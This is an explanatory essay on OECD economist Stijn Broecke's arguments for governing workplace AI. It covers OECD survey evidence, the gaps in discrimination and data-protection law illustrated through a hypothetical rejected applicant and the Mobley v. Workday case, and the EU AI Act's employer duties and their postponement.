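# Stijn Broecke on governing the use of AI in the workplace

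## Who Stijn Broecke is and why he argues for policy action

Stijn Broecke is a senior economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies and recommends better ones. He leads its Future of Work initiative. According to IZA, a labour economics institute where he has been a research fellow since 2016, he also manages a large research programme on how artificial intelligence affects the labour market. He has a doctorate in economics from the University of London and has also worked for Mozambique's health ministry, the British civil service and the African Development Bank.

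Broecke focuses on what governments should do as employers bring AI into hiring, supervision and production. Some employers already use it to sift CVs, assign tasks and evaluate staff. Using software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers in place of a manager is usually called algorithmic management, a term that the OECD's *AI and work* applies to simple software as well as AI. Broecke thinks governments should act now by keeping their existing laws up to date, backing them with standards and oversight, and involving workers and employers in the decisions.

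### Which texts carry his views

The OECD publishes a great deal on AI at work, and Broecke wrote only part of it. The central text is the *Employment Outlook 2023*, the OECD's annual report on labour markets. The OECD (2023) credits him as its co-editor, with Andrea Bassanini, and as lead author of chapter 2, which introduces the chapters on AI. Other economists wrote the chapters with most of the policy detail. Angelica Salvi del Pero and Annelore Verhagen led the one on the ethical problems of AI, and Sandrine Cazes led the one on unions and employers. Stefano Scarpetta, the director of the OECD's employment department, signed the editorial, so its calls for urgent action are his, though Broecke's chapter contains very similar ones.

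Broecke was also the sole author of a 2023 paper on AI in recruitment, and he wrote the report on the first OECD surveys of AI at work with two colleagues, Marguerita Lane and Morgan Williams. Readers could easily credit him with other OECD work on the subject. *Using AI in the Workplace* (OECD, 2024) draws heavily on the survey report but lists no author. Lane, not Broecke, testified for the OECD before a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2023. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she said that firms mostly see AI automating tasks rather than whole jobs.

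### The argument of chapter 2

In 2019 the *Employment Outlook*, which Broecke also co-edited, judged mass technological unemployment unlikely. In *Artificial intelligence and the labour market*, Broecke (2023) explains that the OECD reopened the question four years later because AI had improved so much that in some areas people could hardly tell its output from a person's. To illustrate, he prints two paragraphs about AI and workers, then reveals that ChatGPT wrote the second. He also reports that AI could already answer 80% of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions in the OECD's test of adult skills.

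At the time, fewer than 10% of firms used AI, though about a third of large firms did. Broecke expected adoption to rise soon because the biggest barrier was cost, and costs were falling fast. Training an image classifier, for instance, had become 63.6% cheaper since 2018.

Broecke expects AI to raise productivity, improve products, reduce dangerous or tedious tasks, and increase pay for some workers. But he also sees risks, starting with jobs. Earlier automation mostly took over routine work, whereas AI had advanced furthest in non-routine thinking tasks such as deductive reasoning, so managers, engineers and lawyers were among the most exposed. AI can also make work more intense and stressful, intrude on privacy, and repeat old biases on a larger scale. A biased system applies the same bias to every decision, and it makes many more decisions, much faster, than a prejudiced recruiter.

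Broecke concedes the obvious objection to policy action, that AI had not yet eliminated many jobs. He suggests two reasons: adoption was still low, and firms may prefer to wait for people to quit or retire rather than dismiss them. In either case the losses would come late, and a government that waited for them would respond late. This is a decent argument for watching closely and having training ready, but a weaker one for any particular law, because the data so far would look the same if AI were never going to eliminate many jobs. The case for new rules has to rest more on the other risks. A hiring tool that screens out qualified women harms them as soon as an employer starts using it, whatever happens to total employment.

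Broecke wants policy to make AI trustworthy. The OECD uses this term for AI that respects rights, is transparent, explainable (people can understand the reasons for its results) and safe, and has someone accountable for it. The rights he lists include workers' right to organise, which a definition written for AI in general could easily leave out.

His second reason to act is aimed at people who worry that rules will slow AI down. He argues that decisive action also helps innovation and adoption by reducing uncertainty. The chapter offers no data for this, and his other work gives it mixed support. In the Capgemini Research Institute's *AI and Work*, an essay based on a conversation with him, he reports that employers in 2022 saw cost and a lack of skills as far bigger barriers to AI than government regulation. Clearer regulation would therefore not have done much to speed up adoption at the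 time. Generative AI may have changed that. In the slides *AI and the labour market in Korea*, Broecke (2025) reports that 54% of small and medium-sized firms across several countries named copyright, legal or regulatory concerns as a barrier to using generative AI, more than named a lack of skills, so clear rules would help those firms more.

In discussing what form policy action should take, the chapter focuses on the difference between hard law and soft law. Hard law is binding, and courts or regulators can enforce it. Soft law is voluntary and includes principles, guidelines, standards and codes of conduct. The OECD's own AI Principles of 2019 are soft law. Broecke calls them an "OECD legal instrument", but they express an aspiration shared by the countries that adhere to them, and a worker cannot sue an employer for ignoring them. He notes that governments can write and revise guidelines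 quickly, but that legislation is easier to enforce. In most countries, he adds, laws on data protection, discrimination and consumer protection already address several of the concerns, and governments need to keep those laws current. He mentions AI-specific bills, such as the EU's AI Act (then still a proposal), without endorsing any of them in detail. He gives implementation as much weight as the text of a law, and suggests technical standards, regulators or independent auditors, and guidance for developers and employers. He thinks a mix of these may be necessary.

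The Capgemini essay is a little more definite about the order of events. It says that governments were working on regulation and that "in the meantime" voluntary principles like the OECD's had to guide the development and use of AI. The essay is for business readers, and much of it appeals to their interests. For example, it describes bias in recruitment software as also "a question of lost efficiency", since the software may reject strong but unconventional candidates before a recruiter sees them.

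Besides legislation, Broecke gives a large role to training and to social dialogue, meaning consultation and negotiation among employers, workers' representatives and sometimes government. Social dialogue includes collective bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate agreements on pay and conditions. He thinks dialogue and bargaining can settle AI questions more flexibly than statutes can, though he admits that union membership has fallen in many countries and that neither side knows much about AI. Social dialogue and investment in skills were also his themes in *Stijn Broecke on AI and the labour market* (June 2023), a podcast by Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms.

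The chapter ends with a call for better evidence. Broecke writes that little was known about how AI affects workers, and that anyone studying it is "constantly running after the facts". Yet he titles his policy proposals "The time to act is now". The two positions are compatible if the first measures are cheap or easy to revise, as guidance and training mostly are. He does not discuss how much evidence would be enough to justify an expensive or rigid law.

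### What workers and employers said in 2022

Much of the evidence he did have came from the OECD's own surveys. The OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It asked employers how and why they used AI, and workers what working with it was like. In *The impact of AI on the workplace*, Lane, Williams and Broecke found that both groups were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions. About 80% of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed their work more. AI users were more than four times as likely to say it had improved working conditions as to say it had worsened them.

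In the same surveys, three in five workers worried about losing their job to AI within ten years, and two in five expected AI to lower wages in their sector. The first figure includes workers who were only mildly worried. In chapter 2, Broecke cites the roughly 20% who were very or extremely worried about job loss over that period.

Among workers who said that their employer's AI collected data on them or their work, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform because of it. The share who worried about their privacy was 62% in finance and 51% in manufacturing. More than half in each sector feared that the data would lead to decisions biased against them. These percentages exclude workers who did not report such data collection, some of whom may not have known about it.

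Answers like these are good evidence of pressure and fear, because workers are the right people to ask about their own states of mind. They are weaker evidence on performance. Someone who says that AI made them better at their job is giving an opinion, and employers' answers can be very different. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. But in a European Central Bank survey of June 2026, covered in Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, 56% of those who used AI at work said they completed more work. Both groups may be right, since a worker can finish a task sooner without much change in the firm's output. Users who saw no gain most often blamed the time it took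 to check and correct the AI's results.

Broecke points to a more serious problem in a note to chapter 2. The OECD surveyed only workers who were still at the firm after it adopted AI, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to the technology or left because of it. The results therefore probably overrepresent satisfied workers. He also warns that findings from manufacturing and finance may not hold in other sectors.

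The interviews also predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The OECD did them in January and February of that year, according to Lane's *AI 관련 사용자 및 노동자 대상 OECD 조사의 주요 결과*, a Korean-language summary of the results. The AI these workers had in mind mostly analysed data, caught fraud, ran production processes or helped with maintenance. Their answers are still useful for understanding how people react when an employer brings in a new system and starts collecting data, but not for understanding how generative AI affects office work.

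### The evidence since then

Broecke has kept to his position. Broecke, Ruggiu and colleagues prepared the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea* jointly with the Korea Labor Institute, to give Korean policymakers a range of options. He spoke on policy options at the report's launch in Seoul in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Drives Employment Growth in the Service Sector*. His slides from November 2025 end with five recommendations to governments: fund more training, encourage social dialogue, offer benefits and job-search help to people who need them, ensure that no group is left behind, and ensure that AI is safe and trustworthy. He also states in them that there is "little evidence" of AI reducing employment overall in OECD countries, but the chart supporting this covers 2012 to 2022 and so largely predates generative AI.

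In December 2026, the OECD published the first results from a second, much larger round of surveys, with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* covers 14 countries, but a press report on the preliminary results, Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), gives the number as 13. The OECD's summary names no author, so the findings are the organisation's rather than Broecke's.

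The OECD found no widespread job displacement. Over the past year, 39% of employers using AI had added staff and 11% had cut staff, while 12% of employers not using AI had made cuts. Few firms said AI had played a major role in reductions, and 71% of firms using AI expected it to have no effect on their headcount in the coming year. Workers were more worried, with 16% seriously fearing they would lose their job to AI within a year, twice the share who knew of any AI-related cuts at their own employer.

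Some groups fared worse than average. The OECD sees a larger risk for people early in their careers, the low-skilled and employees of large firms. Among firms that linked cuts to AI, 47% said that beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. This differs from chapter 2, where the highly educated were the most exposed, but exposure only means that AI can do some of the tasks in a job. Broecke had already suggested in the Capgemini essay that highly skilled workers might adapt more easily and gain more, and the new results fit that suggestion better than the idea that AI mainly threatens professionals.

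The employers who cut staff because of AI also did so much as he had expected. Kommersant reports that 38% of them only froze hiring, 28% only dismissed people and 31% did both. Hiring freezes are hard to detect in a survey about headcount. A firm that hired two people but would have hired five without AI still counts among the 39% that grew.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, matched Danish firms' answers about AI use to monthly wage records and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms that had not adopted it. The whole gap came from reduced hiring, with no rise in layoffs, and it was widest in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which is hard to reconcile with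 the OECD's warning about large employers. Total employment in Denmark had barely changed, because these firms employ too few people to affect it much.

There is now some hard evidence of the slow adjustment that Broecke described in 2023, at least in one small country. This evidence strengthens his case for training and employment services, especially for people looking for a first job. It isn't relevant to whether a hiring tool is fair or how closely an employer may monitor its staff, which depend largely on what the law already forbids.

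## Whether existing law is enough

Much of what an employer could do wrong with AI was illegal long before AI. A firm may not turn away job applicants because they are women, even if software makes the decision, and a warehouse has to be safe whether a foreman or a program sets the pace. People disagree about how well these laws work once software makes or shapes decisions. Some governments think they are enough with some added guidance. The report that Broecke co-edited treats them as a foundation with gaps, and several labour-law scholars think they miss most of the harm.

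### Three views of the same laws

The British government made the best-known case for existing law in a white paper of March 2023, which Salvi del Pero and Verhagen describe in their chapter of the *Employment Outlook 2023*. Ministers argued that an AI statute was unnecessary because laws in many areas already protected people. They set out five principles, including fairness and a way to contest decisions, and asked regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive to work out what these meant in their own fields. This approach lets regulators treat the dangers of a tool that ranks CVs differently from those of a tool that steers a forklift, and guidance is quick to revise. In 2021, Japan's economy ministry had similarly judged binding rules for AI in general unnecessary for the time being.

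Courts have also applied old laws to new tools. In 2013 New Zealand's Employment Court overturned a dismissal partly because the employer had relied on a psychometric test that it could not explain. The employee never learned whether the test used AI, but this hardly mattered, because he had a right to comment before the decision and could not comment on a result without knowing where it came from. In 2019 an Australian court found that a sawmill had unfairly dismissed a worker who refused to sign in with a fingerprint scanner. Laws like these set out an employer's duties to workers, so they still apply when the tool changes.

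Both governments have since taken limited steps. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use and sets no penalties. Britain's Labour government, elected in 2024, promised binding rules only for developers of the most powerful models. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then loosened Britain's limits on fully automated decisions. This makes Britain's reliance on existing law harder to defend, because relaxing that law reduces the protection it provides.

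Salvi del Pero and Verhagen accept that existing law is the right place to start. They worry that legislators did not write it with AI in mind and that courts had decided few cases, which left its reach unclear. They recommend following the case law and amending statutes where the rulings expose gaps. They also doubt that soft law alone can fill those gaps.

Broecke (2023) takes much the same line in his own working paper on recruitment, *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Matching*. He says that regulating AI should begin with a search for loopholes and ambiguities in a country's existing laws. He cites the researchers Misuraca and van Noordt, who warn of a "gold rush" among would-be rule-makers who ignore existing institutions. His approach is useful because it requires anyone who wants a new law to first identify something that existing laws don't cover.

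Broecke also has some evidence for his claim that clear rules can help adoption. The private employment agencies he interviewed repeatedly said they needed clear boundaries. But a manager at a consulting company told him that regulation scares smaller firms into waiting, and Broecke cites research that found a marked short-term fall in venture investment after the EU's data-protection law took effect.

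Abraha, Silberman and Adams-Prassl (2022), whom Salvi del Pero and Verhagen cite, argue that general data-protection law does not deal well with employment, where employers have more power and information than workers, and workers have interests as a group. Discrimination law has the same difficulty. Both kinds of law mostly depend on an individual to notice a harm, prove it and complain, and software makes harms harder to notice and prove. A judge who is willing to apply existing law to AI may therefore never get the chance. If this is right, the successes in New Zealand and Australia are weak evidence that existing law is enough, because both workers knew exactly what their employer had done to them.

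### Where the OECD found gaps

The OECD's 2024 paper *Using AI in the Workplace* assesses existing law separately for each risk. The OECD concludes that anti-discrimination law applies to AI in theory but may have loopholes, and that opaque systems make decisions hard to contest in countries where individuals have to bring the case themselves.

Broecke's recruitment paper helps explain why. Employers and job sites use AI to write vacancies, choose who sees them, sift CVs, rank candidates and sometimes analyse faces and voices in interviews. Many candidates are therefore rejected before any person is involved. He cites an experiment in which Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advertisement for science and technology jobs that was intended to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it, because advertisers pay more to reach young women and the system was minimising cost. No one intended this result,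 and a woman who never saw the advertisement would not have known to complain.

Broecke therefore thinks data-protection law may matter as much as discrimination law in uncovering bias. The strongest such law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights to see their data, learn about automated decisions and contest them. Article 22 also gives them a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions.

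But the OECD finds "significant enforcement gaps" even in the EU. The GDPR also leaves specific rules on employment to the member states, so protection varies. Germany is one of the few that wrote such rules, but its own expert council concluded in 2022 that they left too much uncertainty and that the country should regulate AI in employment by law. In most US states, employers face very few limits on collecting data about their workers. If anything, the OECD overstates American law, since it lists the Algorithmic Accountability Act among existing rules when it was only a bill.

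Consent is a weak protection in any of these places, because an applicant who refuses to let software assess her may reasonably expect to lose the job. Maryland, for example, bans facial recognition in job interviews unless the candidate signs a waiver, which gives little protection to someone who needs work. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, regards workers' consent as a problematic basis for using their data because it is unlikely to be freely given. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen write as though the GDPR always required employers to obtain consent. Broecke is more careful, noting that the GDPR does not require it for automated hiring tools as such. Instead of seeking consent, an employer might argue that it could not process thousands of applications, and so could not hire anyone, without the tool.

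Human oversight, meaning that a person can review, change or stop a decision, has a similar weakness. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, whom Broecke cites, point out that nearly all hiring and firing decisions involve a human, but that the human may do very little. After critics accused Amazon of automatically firing over 10% of its employees for low productivity, the company replied that supervisors could always override the system, but this does not show how often they did.

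Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's answer automation bias. In the research Broecke reviews, people rely on the computer more when they are busy, and training helps only partly. The software's design can also help. Recruiters were more satisfied with their decisions when they saw the software's ranking only after going through the applications themselves, and people defer less to a tool that shows the confidence level of its answers. A legal requirement for "a human in the loop" does not guarantee that this person will have enough time, training or well-designed software.

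Health and safety law looks better because it puts the duty on the employer. In most countries, employers must assess and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt, and that duty doesn't exclude software. The OECD sees the main gap in mental health. Pressure from monitoring can cause stress or lead workers to skip safety steps. Automating routine tasks can also make work more demanding by removing the easier moments that gave people a rest. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen report doubts about whether safety rules properly cover this kind of strain, and the OECD adds that labour inspectors may not know how to look for it.

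Consumer law sometimes applies where other laws don't. A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue, which sells interview software, was deceptively marketing its system as more objective than human managers. HireVue then announced that it would stop analysing candidates' facial expressions, without any rejected applicant having to prove anything.

### One rejected applicant

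Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a CV-screening tool shortlists 60 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rate is 30% for men and 18% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an employer may be at risk of a discrimination claim if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Here the tool would have had to shortlist 24 women to meet that threshold. The rule ignores how many people applied. With 300 applicants, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 40 if men and women had equal prospects. With 30 applicants, the same difference in rates could easily be due to chance. Even a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance doesn't prove discrimination, since the men who applied may have been better qualified.

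In the EU, each of the 82 rejected women can ask the employer for the data it holds on her and, if the decision was fully automated, for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The employer can easily reply that the decision was not fully automated because a recruiter looked over the shortlist.

The EU's Court of Justice has made that reply harder to defend. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people can demand an explanation of how a system actually used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court assess that claim. Both cases concerned credit, but a CV score that decides who gets an interview is not very different.

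All this would tell her only about her own score. To work out the 0.6 ratio she needs everyone else's results, and data-protection law gives her no right to those. EU equality law helps at the next stage. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. She could then claim indirect discrimination, which covers a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. But the employer has the ratio, which is the fact she would most like to start with.

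In the US she would probably learn less at the outset, because there is no federal equivalent of the GDPR and the state and city rules are patchy. New York City requires employers to tell candidates about automated hiring tools, but the Illinois law that Broecke describes covers AI in video interviews and would not apply to the screening of a CV.

She could sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lawyers read as banning two kinds of discrimination. One kind, disparate treatment, is intentional, and she would struggle to show intent if the tool never used applicants' sex. The legal scholar Stephanie Bornstein argues that an employer who knowingly trains a tool on discriminatory past decisions might still be liable, but admits this would be very hard to prove.

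Disparate impact is the more promising claim. It covers neutral practices that harm one group more than another, and a ratio of 0.6 would be good initial evidence. The employer can answer that the tool is a business necessity because it predicts who will do the job well. Pauline Kim, another legal scholar Broecke draws on, finds this defence circular. The software chooses people using statistical links with success at work, so it will nearly always seem "job-related" if the law requires only a statistical link. Kim would make the employer show that neither the data nor the model is biased. A more basic problem is that our applicant may have to sue to obtain the figures she needs to judge whether suing is worthwhile.

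An employer who noticed the ratio and wanted to correct it would also face legal uncertainty. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion test because no Black firefighter scored high enough. The court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed. Some lawyers infer that adjusting an algorithm to help women would also be illegal. Kim disagrees because New Haven acted after people had taken the test, whereas an employer could adjust its software before using it. Broecke wants legislators to look for this kind of ambiguity first, and a short amendment could resolve it.

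### What the courts have decided

The OECD described case law as limited in 2023, and its best example of existing law working came from Italy. Deliveroo had used an algorithm to score its riders on reliability and engagement, and riders with high scores got first choice of shifts. Around the start of 2021, a court in Bologna found that this was indirect discrimination, because the system marked down riders who missed a shift whatever the reason, including illness, an emergency or a strike. Trade unions brought the case, so no single rider had to work out how the algorithm had treated them. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen also cite a Dutch ruling that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR by deactivating five drivers' accounts through automated processing.

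Both cases involved platforms that manage people through an app, so it was fairly obvious that software had played a part. This is harder to tell in ordinary recruitment, where the main test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit that began in 2023. Derek Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He and other applicants allege discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools are not trained to use or identify these characteristics.

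The applicants have done well on points of law. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which people could choose to join. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts had ruled the other way. A ruling in June addressed who is responsible when an employer buys its software from someone else. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination. Broecke had raised the question of responsibility in 2023, quoting a HireVue contract that left all compliance with hiring law to the customer. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused in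 July to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

The facts are proving much harder to establish than the law. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and each must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence this happened to the overwhelming majority of them. In its filings, detailed in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that 112 of the employers in the applicants' statements had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. It also says the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data did not include it.

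These are one side's arguments, and the judge will not hear them until March 2027. If Workday is right, many of these people have no claim. The case began in 2023, and at the end of 2026 the two sides are still arguing over whether the software assessed most of the people suing. This dispute strongly supports the OECD's point about people who can't see how an employer judged them, but it gives less support to the idea that discrimination law doesn't cover AI, since the judge has mostly found that it can.

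American law has also become harder to enforce, though Congress has not changed it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The agency that enforces job discrimination law had by then deleted its guidance on AI in hiring. Private lawsuits can continue, and Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts more of them, along with more claims by state agencies. But enforcement now depends more on individuals, who are least able to find out what the software did.

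So "limited" still fairly describes the case law on biased hiring tools, though it is less accurate for the law on automated decisions and data. *Mobley* has settled several questions about who can sue and who can be sued, but not whether the software discriminates.

### What governments rely on

The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) reviews measures in the G7 countries, the EU and several Latin American economies, and finds that in most policy areas governments deal with AI mainly through existing labour-market frameworks. This does not show whether they are satisfied with the old laws or have not got round to writing new ones. Policies aimed specifically at AI are most developed for skills and adoption. They are still emerging elsewhere, particularly on privacy, transparency and accountability, where the rejected applicant would need the most help.

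## What AI-specific rules should add

Above all, the rejected applicant lacked information. AI-specific rules can require an employer to tell her that software ranked her and to explain the ranking. They can also require a bias check before anyone uses the tool. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen argue for such rules in chapter 6 of the *Employment Outlook 2023*.

### Why voluntary rules need binding ones

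Soft law is quick to revise, and different governments can agree on principles more easily than on statutes. Guidance can also turn a broad law into instructions that a recruiter can follow. For example, a British government body worked with the recruitment industry's trade association to write a practical guide to hiring tools.

But a firm can ignore all of it. Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies publish principles without changing what they do. In a 2019 survey by Genesys, 54% of workers thought their company should have a written policy on the ethical use of AI, but only 23% of employers had one. Another 31% had no policy but thought they should.

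Legislation is harder to ignore, but it is slow to change because a parliament has to debate it. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen therefore favour laws that put heavy obligations only on risky uses, with regular reviews of which uses count as risky. They also recommend regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under supervision and regulators learn which rules need changing. They want countries to keep their rules consistent, because conflicting standards cost small firms the most.

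Some evidence suggests that legal clarity matters to business. In a European Commission survey, firms that did not use AI named liability for damage as their biggest barrier, tied with a lack of funding. This is better evidence that clear rules encourage adoption than anything Broecke offers in chapter 2. But firms that worry about liability may want less of it rather than clearer rules about it.

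### The duties they propose

The simplest duty is to disclose the use of AI, which people often don't notice. In a 2019 global survey, 34% of people thought they had recently dealt with AI, but judging by the services they said they used, 84% had.

Impact assessments and audits are meant to find problems before anyone has to complain. In an assessment, the developer or employer looks for likely harms before using a system and again afterwards. In an audit, an outsider checks the system. New York City requires audits of some hiring tools, but experts had not agreed on what an audit should contain or who should carry it out. An auditor paid by the vendor may also be too lenient.

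An employer can explain an AI-based decision without describing everything that happens inside the model. It can list the main factors behind the decision and how much each one counted, or it can give a counterfactual, such as telling an employee that she would have been promoted with better English and three more years of experience. Somebody still has to check that the counterfactual is fair. If she would have been promoted had she never taken maternity leave, that would reveal a legal problem. Simplifying a model so that people can follow it may also make it less accurate, and small firms will find the extra work hardest to afford.

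The proposals also include human oversight. A person "in the loop" may have to approve each decision, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and checks its decisions. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen acknowledge that neither phrase had a fixed legal meaning, so a law that uses them without defining them lets the employer decide how much the person does.

Finally, workers need to be able to contest a decision, which requires knowing who is responsible for it. That can be hard to determine when one company develops a system, another sells it, an employer uses it and the system keeps learning from new data. The duties support each other, because a good explanation can also reveal bias and show whose mistake it was. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen see this as a way to limit the number of rules.

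The later *Seizing the opportunities and managing the risks*, the policy chapter of the OECD's 2025 Korea report prepared by Broecke, Ruggiu and colleagues, is more cautious about new law. It recommends much the same protections, but it advises governments to improve enforcement of existing law first. They should then ask whether they need new rules, and whether these should cover the technology itself, certain uses of it, or consequences such as a loss of privacy. Duties should be proportionate to the risk and may need to be lighter for small firms. The chapter describes the EU's broad statute, Switzerland's selective amendments and Japan's reliance on voluntary effort without ranking them. Korea's own AI Basic Act relies more on principles than on detailed requirements.

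### What the EU AI Act requires of employers

The EU's AI Act is the fullest attempt to write these duties into law. It bans a few uses of AI and allows others, which it calls high-risk, only under specified obligations. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists employment as one of eight sensitive areas in the Act's Annex III, along with areas such as education and law enforcement.

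The high-risk uses include recruitment, promotion, dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating workers. They are classed as high-risk because such systems can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, as the preamble explains (*Recital 57*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Software that allocates tasks also counts if it bases this on someone's behaviour or personal traits. A program that directs drivers' work all day may therefore fall outside the category if it simply gives the next delivery to the nearest free driver.

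Systems are exempt from the high-risk category if they only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improve something a person has already done. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing for employers by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. An employer therefore could not qualify just by having a recruiter approve every shortlist. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is software that a job agency's caseworkers rely on heavily to choose candidates. The GDPR leaves employers more room to avoid its rules by involving a person.

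Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. The provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, look for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. For employment tools, it normally assesses its own compliance. Outside assessment bodies currently have a role only in biometrics, one of the areas listed in Annex III. The Act therefore requires hiring software to be checked but does not require an independent audit, which would make the check more credible.

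The deployer, usually the employer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it. Before using a high-risk system at work, it must also inform the affected workers and their representatives, according to a paragraph in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Another paragraph requires deployers to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them, which would include telling job applicants.

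The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She cannot use Article 86 to have the decision changed, and she would still not learn that the tool had shortlisted women at 0.6 times the rate of men. But the provider would have had to look for that kind of bias, and equality authorities could request its documentation.

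The Act's outright bans are narrower. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to software that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of her emails. The Act also bans using biometric data to work out whether someone belongs to a trade union.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to keep or introduce laws, and to encourage collective agreements, that are more favourable to workers than the Act.

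### A later start, and an exemption for older tools

Employers were supposed to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. The ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2025.

EU legislators blamed the delay on missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the demands on high-risk systems are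 themselves excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the extra time will not help much, because firms will face the same obligations in 2027.

For workers, the treatment of older tools may matter more than the new date. The high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. Because the exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy, an employer could buy an unchanged CV-screening tool in 2029 and have no duties to applicants under these rules. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the system is unchanged, but private employers have no such deadline. Developers revise AI products often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption. But the exemption also gives developers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a tool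 fairer.

The omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, so on paper people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Because of that delay, an employer who received a request now could argue that the right doesn't cover any systems yet.

The omnibus also weakened one general duty. Employers using AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. But the omnibus lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This gives them a firmer legal basis for testing hiring tools, but does not require them to do so.

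### What has overtaken the OECD's account

Some of the OECD's descriptions are now out of date. *Using AI in the Workplace* stated in 2024 that the AI Act did not mention explainability. Article 86 of the Act requires an explanation of the main factors behind a decision, which is the kind Salvi del Pero and Verhagen had in mind, though it does not require anyone to explain a model's inner workings.

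They also praised Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have required plain-language explanations and divided responsibility among those who design, develop and operate a system. The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau's government ended the parliamentary session, but the Korea report still described it as a proposal late that year. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. Chapter 6 describes broad AI bills in Canada, the EU and the United States, and only the EU's became law.

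The loss of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive may matter more to someone with a discrimination claim. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them, including through discrimination and breaches of privacy, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. The EU did modernise its product liability rules, but these mainly compensate people for injury and damage, not for being turned down for a job.

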